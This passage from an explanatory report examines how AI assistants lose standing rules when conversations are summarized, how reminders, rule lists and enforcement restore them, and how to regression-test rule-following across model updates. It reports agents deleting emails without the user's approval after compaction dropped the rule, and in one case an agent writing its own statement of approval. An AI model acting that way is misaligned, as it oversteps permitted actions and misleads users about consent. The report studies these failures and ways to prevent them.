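| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The summarizer affects the violation rate about twice as much as the agent does. Averaged across the table, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on the summarizer, and from 29% to 55% depending on the agent. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent is therefore a little too strong. Still, someone who chooses a careful model for the work could lose much of the benefit if the tool uses another model for its summaries.

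The software that summarizes the conversation also affects whether models break rules. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in Chen's main test of the seven models, but it broke rules in 70% of 20 trials with LangMem, a ready-made summarizing component. When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, rule survival fell from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Where the rule was kept made an even clearer difference. When Chen put it in a system message, which the software preserved, compaction did not increase violations. Compaction increased violations by 50 points when the same rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was part of a tool's output.

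The figure for memory seems to conflict with Tom's Hardware, which reported that rules in OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file survive compaction. Both can be true, because a file survives if the program reloads it after each summary, but a note that the program read into the conversation only once gets summarized like everything else. Whether custom instructions and project files survive also depends on whether the program reloads them.

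Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between losing a rule and breaking it. In SWE-chat, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Chen's test always ends with a request to do the forbidden thing, so it measures the risk when a rule is needed, while SWE-chat also reflects how rarely rules are needed.

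### Several summaries in a row

A long project can be summarized many times. If each summary independently keeps a rule with probability *s*, the chance that the rule survives *n* summaries is *s*ⁿ. At the 81% rate from SWE-chat, about 35% of the rules would survive five summaries (0.81⁵), or about 25% at the second judge's rate of 75.5%.

The calculation assumes that every rule is equally likely to be lost in each summary, which the SWE-chat results already contradict. If 94% of feature requests and 74% of all other constraints survive each summary, 72% of the feature requests and 22% of the other constraints remain after five summaries, or 40% overall. In the most extreme case, the first summary would remove all the rules prone to being lost, and the remaining 81% would last indefinitely.

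Surviving one summary may also change a rule's chances of surviving the next. The rule is now in a short text, perhaps under a heading for constraints, so the next summarizer can easily copy it. But the first summary may have reworded "never delete without asking" as "user is cautious about deletions", which is easier to drop.

ProgramBench offers a rough check. Its first summaries kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had independently kept the same share, only about 3% of the rules would have been left in the tenth, but 36% were. Rules therefore disappeared much more slowly than the simple formula predicts, even though the later points on the curve come mostly from models that lose more rules. Slower loss can still lead to many violations. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds.

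### Testing your own tool

Results vary so much between tools that users with important rules need to test the tools they use. The test should measure whether a rule stays in the summary separately from whether the agent follows it, because an agent can break a rule that the summary kept or happen to obey one that the summary omitted.

1. Make a copy of the folder or mailbox, so that nothing of value is at risk.
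2. State the rule once, in the first message. Give the assistant ordinary work until the context is nearly full, and check that it follows the rule up to that point.
3. Let the tool compact the conversation, or use its command for doing so, and save the summary if the tool shows it.
4. Score survival. The rule counts as present if someone who had read only the summary would know what to do. "The user is reviewing old emails" doesn't preserve an instruction to wait for approval. If the tool hides its summaries, ask for a list of current instructions in a separate copy of the chat. As explained earlier, a wrong answer there doesn't prove that the rule is gone.
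5. Score compliance in another copy. Send a request that makes breaking the rule tempting but doesn't permit it, such as "Carry on tidying up."
6. Repeat step 5 with the rule restated directly after the summary, and again in a run that never contained the rule. These show the best compliance to expect and how the assistant behaves by default.
7. Repeat everything with at least 20 newly written summaries. Continuing one summary 20 times gives more information about compliance but none about survival.

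If *c* is compliance after compaction, *d* is compliance without the rule and *r* is compliance with the rule restated, the share of the rule's effect that remains is

(*c* − *d*) / (*r* − *d*).

Wang and colleagues used this measure to test six rules with gpt-oss-120b, which could write freely and call tools. The model complied 27.8% of the time without the rule, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the rule restated, so about 6% of the rule's effect remained after compaction. With the full history and no compaction, it complied 73.4% of the time. A tester who compared 31.8% with 99.7% would therefore blame compaction for some failures that also happen in a long chat without it.

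The separate scores can be used to estimate how much better summaries would have helped in the inbox experiment. The summaries lost the rule in 75% of sessions. The agent deleted emails in 37% of those sessions and in 8% of the sessions where the rule survived, for an overall rate of 30%. A summarizer that never lost the rule would probably have lowered the overall rate to between 8% and the 13% that the researchers measured when they restated the rule. Preventing the remaining deletions would require another safeguard, such as a deletion tool that can't run without the user's approval.

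## Keeping a rule in force

The remedy depends on why the rule failed. If compaction removed the rule, someone has to put it back. If the model can still read the rule but often breaks it, a reminder may help. If the model miscounts words, a program that counts them will help more than a reminder. Users can apply some of these remedies themselves, but others require a developer or the company that trains the model.

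### Restating the rule

When an assistant stops following a rule, most people start by repeating it. Zhu and Yuan tested this on the 79 failures in their main experiment by sending a message that quoted the rule and asked the model to follow it fully again. Going by their rates, 49 of the failures (62%) recovered fully and 12 (15%) did not improve at all. These figures are a rough guide, because some of the 79 replies had obeyed the rule and missed only the immediate request. In the inbox reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, restating the lost rule cut unauthorised deletions from 30% of sessions to 13%.

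In September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared different reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 14 turns. After every second turn, four judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. The average score started at 26 to 28 in every condition, then fell as the models slipped out of character.

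| Reminder | When the model got it | Final score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences telling it to remember its persona | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| The same two sentences | After measured drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| The whole persona description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| The whole persona description | After measured drift | 12.9 | 38% |
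| A new instruction correcting specific behaviours | After measured drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Quoting the full text worked somewhat better than a general reminder. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it typically led to four or five reminders instead of three. By the time the judges had measured enough drift to trigger a reminder, the model was already well out of character.

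The 87% probably overstates what a user could achieve, because the model that wrote the corrections saw the judges' ratings for each symptom, and those same ratings made up the final score. A persona is also vaguer than most standing rules, and nobody has shown that the percentages apply to a rule about lists. Still, a specific correction such as "your last reply had two bulleted lists, so write the next one in paragraphs" is likely to work better than a general reminder such as "remember my instructions".

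Each reminder stayed in the context for one reply. Scores held roughly steady over stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one, although the stretches without one include the steep early decline before any reminders. A user's own reminder stays in the chat, so its effect may last longer, but it also takes up space in the context. Adding a 40-token rule to each of 250 messages uses 10,000 tokens. It makes more sense to repeat the rule just before a request where breaking it would do harm, such as "now tidy up the folder".

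### Does drift level off?

If drift keeps growing, a user will need more and more reminders. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a test model and GPT-4.1 assigned to possible next tokens. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. They describe the divergence *D* at turn *t* with the equation

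*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *g* is the systematic change from one turn to the next, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* lowers high values and raises low ones, *D* hovers around an equilibrium. Suppose *g* closes half the gap at every turn. A reminder that pushes *D* 8 points below its equilibrium leaves it 4 points below after one turn and 1 point below after three. On this account, a single reminder wears off, and only regular reminders lower the long-run level.

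Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B played customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating of how well the replies fitted that goal from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The paper also mentions reductions of up to 30%, which do not match these main results. In a separate rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

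The evidence for a pull towards equilibrium is weak. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line, *D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ, and took a negative *b* as a sign of this pull. But *b* would also be about −1 if *D* varied at random around a constant, and the estimates for Llama 3.1 70B are −1.05 and −1.01. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the estimate is −2.4, which would imply swings that grow from turn to turn.

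The results suggest that divergence stayed fairly flat, but the rewriting task lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out the slow decline that SEQUOR found over 50. Diverging from GPT-4.1 is also different from breaking a rule, since a model can choose quite different words and still follow a rule against lists.

### Moving or rewording the rule

Starting a new chat removes the accumulated text, including any earlier violations the model might copy, but the new chat also lacks everything else from the old one. A summary written by the assistant to carry over can omit the rule, just as compaction can, and pasting in old replies may bring the bulleted lists back. Typing the rule again at the top of the new chat is safer.

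Users can also move the rule to custom instructions or a project file. It then survives compaction if the product supplies the text again afterwards, as Chen found with preserved system messages. But the rule can still fade. Zhu and Yuan's test template put the rule in the system prompt, and the models still sometimes broke it.

Firm wording mainly helps a rule survive a summary. When gpt-oss-120b summarized the tool-use histories with OpenClaw's prompt, 24% of plainly worded rules survived. Opening the rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised survival to 38%, and also adding "For the rest of this session" gave 37%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, no wording raised survival above 2.5%. Wording made even less difference while the model could still read the rule. Zhu and Yuan rephrased 50 rules in three ways without changing their meaning, and the scores of the three models they tested changed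 by no more than three points.

### Keeping a separate list of rules

Developers can store rules outside the conversation, where summarizing can't remove them. Wang and colleagues built an extractor around a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It reads each user message and adds any standing rule it finds to a list. After compaction, the program attaches the list to the summary.

The percentages in the table are averages over several summarizing methods. The researchers measured compliance by having a model choose between two answers, only one of which followed the rule, so guessing would score about 50%.

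| Type of history | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Joined chats | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

Restating the rule just before the question gave 94% to 98%, only slightly better than the list. Telling the summarizer to preserve rules worked less well, and survival stayed below 40% in the joined chats. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to process a 100,000-token history with about 257 user messages, or about 0.05 seconds per message. It reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a file that the agent opens.

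Chen's version, called constraint pinning, reinserts the exact text of the rule after every compaction. Across seven models, violations fell from 30% to zero in 189 trials, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. It did not make agents refuse too much: in a separate test of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, they completed 99% with pinning and 90% with the rule only in the full conversation. But pinning needs a rule that can be quoted, so it doesn't work for preferences that the user only hints at.

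A separate list of rules matters just as much when an application searches the old conversation instead of summarizing it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes REA, a system that retrieves earlier exchanges resembling the current question. This kind of search tends to miss a rule such as "start all replies with O" when the user asks about sport, because the rule and the question have nothing in common. REA therefore keeps rules in a separate block of text and supplies them at every turn.

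With the full conversation and no memory system, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 5.76 on a code-checked test of rule-following. REA raised this to 8.18, but without the separate block the score fell to 1.95. A version of REA that kept all previous replies scored 6.63, while one that discarded them all scored 7.89, which fits the earlier evidence that models copy their own mistakes. All of REA's tests used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

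Any such list depends on recognising which messages are rules. REA's detector found 89% of the rules in a set of 418 messages, but only 62% of the messages it flagged were rules. Missing rules seems to do more harm than including irrelevant messages. When Hong and colleagues removed every rule from the block, the score dropped to about 2.0, whereas adding one irrelevant message lowered it only to about 7.7. They did not test a list like the one that detector might produce, in which more than a third of the entries are irrelevant.

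Zhu and Yuan go further with structured state anchoring, which supplies the active rule at every turn, rewrites it as a condition that a program or judge can check, and generates the reply again, up to twice, if the check fails. They report these scores at turn 12, for satisfying both the rule and the request:

| Model | Without anchoring | With anchoring | Extra tokens | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
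| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 78.4% | 47% | 112% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 96.0% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 99.2% | 18% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 98.4% | 22% | 42% |

The gains may be inexact, because the scores with and without anchoring probably come from different sets of dialogues. The scores without anchoring come from the main test, whose 25 dialogues per model could not produce the 99.2% score reported with anchoring. Supplying the rule at every turn accounted for about 62% of the improvement and added only 13% to the token count, so developers could use that step alone if retries are impractical.

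### Letting users withdraw a pinned rule

A list that keeps a rule in force can also make a model follow it for too long. Zhu and Yuan tested this with seven models and five conversations in which the user changed or withdrew a rule. In one conversation, the user first wanted every reply to end with "END", then changed this to "DONE".

With only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies. When the researchers also supplied an outdated list, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 (74%). With an updated list, they never did. A developer who adds a list without a reliable way to update it could therefore make the assistant worse at following rule changes.

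The simplest safeguard is to show users the list of their standing rules and let them edit or delete entries. Software can also look for messages that withdraw a rule, but it will sometimes misread them. If it misses "lists are fine from now on", the user gets a few more paragraphs than they wanted, but if it takes "yes, delete those two" as permission for all future deletions, the user may lose files. It would make sense to accept apparent withdrawals of style rules automatically and ask the user to confirm when the rule guards against a harmful action.

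### Rules that software can enforce

Reminders and lists still depend on the model to follow the rules. For some rules, the program around the model can detect a violation and block it before it takes effect.

| Rule | What the program can do | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End with "Thank you for asking" | Add the phrase itself | Replies that have to be valid JSON |
| Under 150 words, or no lists | Check the reply before showing it and request another | The model may fail again, and the user waits longer |
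| Run the tests before saving the code | Refuse to save until the log shows a test run | The model may have run the wrong tests |
| Ask before deleting | Block the deletion until the user approves the named files | The agent may have another way to delete them |
| Write formally | Ask a judge to check the reply | The judge makes mistakes |

Blocking can't enforce a rule such as "after each deletion, tell me what you removed", but the program can ask for a missing report.

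Checking and retrying works best when the model's mistakes are random. If a model kept to a word limit in 79% of independent attempts, three attempts in a row would all fail less than 1% of the time. In practice, a request that causes one failure often causes another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 54% would rise to about 90% with three independent attempts, but anchoring raised it only to 78.4%, even with the rule supplied again each time. The score also counts replies that missed the user's request as failures, which may explain part of the gap.

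Enforcement works best for rules about actions. If the deletion tool in the inbox reconstruction had accepted only emails that the user had approved with a button, the agent could not have used it to delete any others, whatever the summary left out. The agent once wrote its own statement of approval, but this would not have worked either, because the tool would not have treated text in the chat as permission.

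The approval step works only if it covers every route to the same result. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can delete a file without calling the deletion tool. Frequent requests are also a problem, because someone who has clicked "yes" fifty times may not read the next request carefully. Clearly listing several files in one request reduces the clicks without giving the agent general permission.

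### Changing the model

The company that trains a model, or anyone else with access to its weights, can change how much influence early instructions have. Li and colleagues, who measured drift in 2024, proposed a method called split-softmax. Leins and colleagues describe it as reserving a minimum share of attention for the system prompt, however long the conversation gets.

Xiang also tried raising the prompt's attention scores as a remedy. For a prompt of *P* tokens and a model now at position *q*, it adds

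*s* × log((*q* + 1) / *P*)

to each of those scores, where *s* sets the strength. In the earlier example of a 200-token rule in a 40,000-token chat with uniform attention, *s* = 0.5 gives each of the rule's tokens about 14 times its former weight relative to the rest. The rule's share of attention rises from 0.5% to roughly 6.6%.

With that setting and the instruction to answer only in French, the share of long replies by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that were entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100% at the strengths Xiang tried. But the share of the larger model's replies that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Xiang had forced the model to keep writing to a fixed length, and much of this text was filler after the story had ended.

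Both the side effect and the benefit were much smaller in ordinary eight-turn conversations. The larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without the boost, and 84% or 91% with it, depending on the boost's strength. With 32 conversations per setting, these differences could be due to chance. A constant boost of the same average size did about as well, so the extra attention seems to matter more than increasing it as the chat gets longer.

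Extra attention to the prompt can also make the model worse at predicting text unrelated to the prompt. On such text, *s* = 0.5 raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2.6% in the small model Pythia-160m, and *s* = 1 raised it by 16.1%. The increase may be smaller when the rule is relevant to the reply.

Companies can instead train models on whole conversations and reward them for keeping to early instructions. Leins and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, who rewarded models for staying in character over many turns and cut inconsistency by more than 55%. That result concerns personas, and training for standing rules would need a wider range of examples, including conversations in which the user withdraws a rule. Without those, the model could learn to keep following rules that no longer apply.

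## Comparing rule-following before and after a model update

After a company updates an assistant, the new version can follow a user's rule differently even when it receives exactly the same wording. To check for this, a tester gives the old and new versions the same conversations and compares their replies, one rule at a time.

### What an update can change

An update can replace the model itself. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026, and existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. A user could therefore start a chat with one model and finish it with another, and the second model would receive the first model's replies as part of the history.

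Other updates don't change the model itself. The company can edit the model's system prompt, as OpenAI did in January 2026, or change which model answers. ChatGPT's automatic setting can switch between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Users who reach their usage limit get a smaller fallback model that doesn't appear in the menu, and OpenAI replaced one of these in April 2026. ChatGPT can therefore follow a rule and then break it later the same day because a different model is answering.

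Default settings change too. On March 17, 2026, OpenAI removed the "Nerdy" style and moved the people using it to the default personality. On October 7, ChatGPT with GPT-6 began choosing automatically between text, visuals and interactive elements. If a user had only banned bulleted lists, it would be unclear whether a side-by-side comparison panel was acceptable.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the launch post for that model, states that edits to custom instructions now apply to ongoing chats, whereas before they applied only to new chats. The FAQ answer on OpenAI's help page seems to contradict this, so it is probably out of date.

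Developers can avoid some of these changes by choosing a dated snapshot. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) gives the example of gpt-3.5-turbo, an alias that pointed first to one snapshot and later to another, so code that used it got the new model without any edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A tester comparing two versions should call each by its snapshot name, because an alias may no longer lead to the old one.

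### Why the same rule can have a new effect

A newer model may follow a rule more literally. In an example from the GPT-5.1 launch post, a user asks for six-word replies and then asks where to travel. GPT-5 gives a six-word suggestion followed by two more paragraphs. GPT-5.1 Instant gives only six words, five of them names of countries. Only the new reply obeys the rule, so a compliance test would record an improvement. But a user who had come to like a short answer with details underneath would have to rewrite the rule to get the details back.

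When a rule calls for judgment, two models can also produce very different results because they start from different habits. In the study *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 24 research papers. The prompt told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should get the two highest ratings. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

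Neither figure is close to 30%, so this is poor evidence that the newer model follows instructions more literally. Without the sentence about acceptance rates, the two models accepted 95% and 21%, so most of the gap exists without the instruction. A rule written to correct one model's habit can push a model without that habit too far in the other direction, as "be concise" may do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

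### An update that made rule-following worse

After ChatGPT moved to GPT-4 Turbo, a user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Custom instructions aren't working anymore* that the new model could state their custom instructions but followed them less well than the old one. One person's impression can't establish a decline, but a much larger test in 2026 did find one after a model update.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August. They sent each model the 300 prompts of IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a prompt as reliably better or worse if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. To test this method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found no reliable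 changes in the shuffled data.

| Update | Change in average score | Prompts reliably better | Prompts reliably worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Even the update that raised the average made results reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed these declines.

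Almost all of the drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol was in exact formatting. On IFBench's loose check, which cleans up a reply's surface formatting before testing it, Sol's score fell by only 0.04 points. Sol produced 585 fewer fully correct replies out of 15,000 than GPT-5.5 did, and 581 more that passed only after the clean-up.

A person reading the reply may not notice a stray formatting mark, but a program that expects an exact format may fail. The loose check is also unsafe for rules about formatting, such as "never use bold", because the clean-up could remove the formatting that the rule forbids.

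The 13.3% figure is probably too high a forecast for everyday rules. Xu and Wu picked IFBench because these models passed many of its prompts only some of the time, which makes changes easier to detect. The prompts were also single messages, so the results don't show whether Sol keeps following a rule for a longer or shorter time in a conversation. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-6.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

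The best-known study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's compliance with several simple instructions fell sharply from March to June.

The largest fall in compliance overstates how much GPT-4's behaviour changed. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, so a check that ignored capitals might have found almost no change.

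On 100 sensitive questions, compliance with the instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" fell from 74% to 19%. Part of this may be because the June version answered fewer of those questions directly (5%, down from 21%) and refusals tend to contain apologies, but that 16-point difference is too small to account for the whole 55-point fall.

Some instructions failed only in combination. GPT-4 could remove quotation marks, or add a comma after each word, about as well in June as in March, but when the prompt asked for both, accuracy dropped by 24 points. Testing each rule separately would miss a failure like this, so some test cases should contain all the rules a user normally has in force.

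In the programming test, the prompt asked for code only. GPT-4's June version wrote better code than the March version but followed this rule less often. In March, 52% of replies ran as delivered, and in June only 10% did, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, 70% of the June replies passed, compared with 52% in March.

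Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study did not show GPT-4 had become less capable, although many people took it as proof. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Companies then regularly adjust its behaviour with fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. A model can therefore stop doing something in response to a particular prompt without losing the ability to do it.

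Their main example was a test that asked the models whether a number was prime. Every number was prime in the version of the study they reviewed. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was doing the calculation.

Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes non-primes and still reports a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%. However, they sampled from all the non-primes in the range, more than half of which are even and so easy to rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, so their set is harder and a better test of whether a model can do the arithmetic.

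In both pairs of results, the June version of GPT-4 usually just answered yes or no, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they saw no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts. If a rule stops working after an update, rewording it is therefore worth trying before concluding that the new model can't follow it. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would, since a workflow that depended on the old behaviour still breaks.

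### From average scores to individual cases

Software developers deal with such problems through regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change. Ma and colleagues examined how to do this for prompts. They had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 classify comments as toxic or not, using four prompts.

The same update can raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. When gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March to its June 2023 snapshot, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included examples. A report that a new model follows instructions better may therefore not hold for a rule worded differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, which tested six families of models in October 2026, also found that the number of new errors depended heavily on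 the prompt, and that new errors appeared even where the newer model did better overall.

Across all the updates that Ma and colleagues studied, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. They concluded that there are too many such changes for a test suite to treat each one as a fault, and that the overall average hides too much, so they recommend comparing results within groups of similar cases. In one of their datasets, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the cases. For standing rules, the obvious way to group cases is by rule.

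*MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. It can be well above zero even when the new model is better on average.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count it as a change when the old and new versions are both wrong but in different ways, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. Suppose an old model often broke the rule against lists, and the user had a program that turned its bullets into sentences. If the new model breaks the rule just as often but with numbered lists, the compliance rate stays the same and the program stops working.

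They then trained small add-ons for new models to reduce negative flips. During training, the add-on imitated the new model where its own prediction was correct and the old model where it was wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Only someone who can train the model can use the method. The tests covered small models on tasks such as summarizing and school mathematics, and did not measure whether models followed standing rules.

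*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026) examined whether signals such as a model's confidence in its answers could predict which cases will flip after an update. Across six updates and six benchmarks, different signals worked for different tasks and none worked for all, so testers still have to run all the cases rather than only those likely to flip.

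### The em dash rule in ChatGPT

For a long time, ChatGPT users complained that it kept using em dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing, after they had told it to stop. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user said ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had saved the rule and then broke it in the same chat. Another asked it to remove the dash from a sentence and got a new sentence with a dash in it. heise online's *Sam Altman* reported that OpenAI had known about the problem.

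On November 12, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 and described it as better at following custom instructions. Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now avoided em dashes if users' custom instructions told it to. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* presented this as the point at which ChatGPT stopped ignoring the instruction. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes Altman calling it a "small-but-happy win" and notes replies from users whose chats still contained em dashes. OpenAI's launch post gives no compliance rates for the old and new models.

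A later experiment in *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) fills part of the gap. In March 2026, Freeburg asked models for essays through the API, without custom instructions or a system prompt. Some prompts set no rule, some banned headers, lists, bold text and other Markdown formatting, and some added "Do not use em dashes" to that ban. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Rule in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
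| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When told not to use any dashes, GPT-4.1 used about two-thirds fewer, but still averaged 3.86 per 1,000 words. At that rate, only about 2% of 1,000-word essays would contain no dashes if they fell at random. In essays of about 5,000 words, the rate under the ban was higher, at 6.97 per 1,000 words.

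GPT-5.4's zero is weak evidence that it followed the rule against em dashes, because it rarely used them without the rule. At its default rate of 0.15 per 1,000 words, a 10,000-word sample would contain one or two on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none even if the rule had no effect. OpenAI's newer model had already mostly stopped using em dashes, so the rule could make little difference. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, used many by default and almost none once the prompt restricted formatting.

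Freeburg tested neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 and used no custom instructions, so the experiment can't confirm what Altman announced. Confirming it would take replies from both the old and new models, each with and without the rule against em dashes. Suppose the old model avoids em dashes in 5% of its replies without the rule and 30% with it, while the new model avoids them in 70% without the rule and 95% with it. Compliance has risen by 65 points, from 30% to 95%, but the rule adds 25 points for both models, so the whole improvement comes from the new model avoiding em dashes more often by default.

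### Running the comparison

Few developers seem to test whether rule-following changes after a model update. *When the Model Retires* (2026) looked at open-source applications whose model a provider had withdrawn, and found that most of the code changes simply replaced the model's name. Only 8% modified a prompt, 11% added a line of testing code, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite in their description.

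For a user or developer with rules that matter, a useful comparison goes like this:

1. Save 20 to 40 real conversations for each rule, cutting each one off at a message that gives the model a chance to break the rule. Keep everything the model received, including custom instructions, and note the settings. Add a few conversations in which the user withdrew the rule, to catch a model that follows rules for too long.
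2. Write the check for each rule before reading any replies. If a judge does the scoring, hide which version wrote each reply and measure the judge's errors on both versions separately.
3. Run both versions on every case at least five times, with the same settings and over the same few days. In a chat product, this is possible only while the old model is still in the menu.
4. Run the old version a second time and compare it with itself. This gives the number of flips to expect when nothing has changed.
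5. Run both versions without the rule, to separate a change in rule-following from a change in habits.
6. For each rule, count the cases that newly fail and the cases that newly pass.

The saved conversations contain the old model's replies, which the new model may copy. The same is true when a company moves an existing chat to a new model. To predict behaviour in new chats, the tester should also replay the user's messages from the beginning and let each model write its own replies.

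Repeated runs matter because, with single runs, many cases appear to change between versions by chance. Suppose both versions follow a rule in 90% of replies on every case. With one run per version, a case has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of passing on the old version and failing on the new one, and the same chance of the reverse. In 200 cases, that means about 18 new failures and 18 new passes, even though both versions follow the rule equally well. If the tester runs each case five times on each version and takes the majority verdict, the expected number drops to fewer than two in each direction.

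Xu and Wu's data show the same problem in practice. They drew one reply per model for each of their 900 questions, which also covered mathematics and general knowledge, and compared the results with those from all 50 replies. Of the 175 cases that went from right to wrong in the single replies, only 87 were reliably worse across all 50. The single replies also missed more than half of the 202 cases that were reliably worse.

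Small tests are hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a manual test of several Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and another that failed a check the next. The paper suggests that the company silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between replies could produce the same result.

If a case drops from five passes out of five to three, the majority verdict is still "pass". The tester should therefore report the average pass rates alongside the flips.

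### Counting flips by rule

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs the same 200 cases on the old and new versions of a model and records one majority verdict per case for each version. The old version passes 180 cases and the new one passes 178, so rule-following looks stable.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Old model passes** | 166 | 14 |
| **Old model fails** | 12 | 8 |

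The difference of two cases is the net result of 26 flips (14 new failures and 12 new passes). The rule against lists accounts for 9 of the failures but only 1 of the passes. If 40 of the cases test that rule and the old model passed 36 of them, compliance with it fell from 90% to 70%. The new model gained a net six cases on the other rules, which offset most of this loss in the total.

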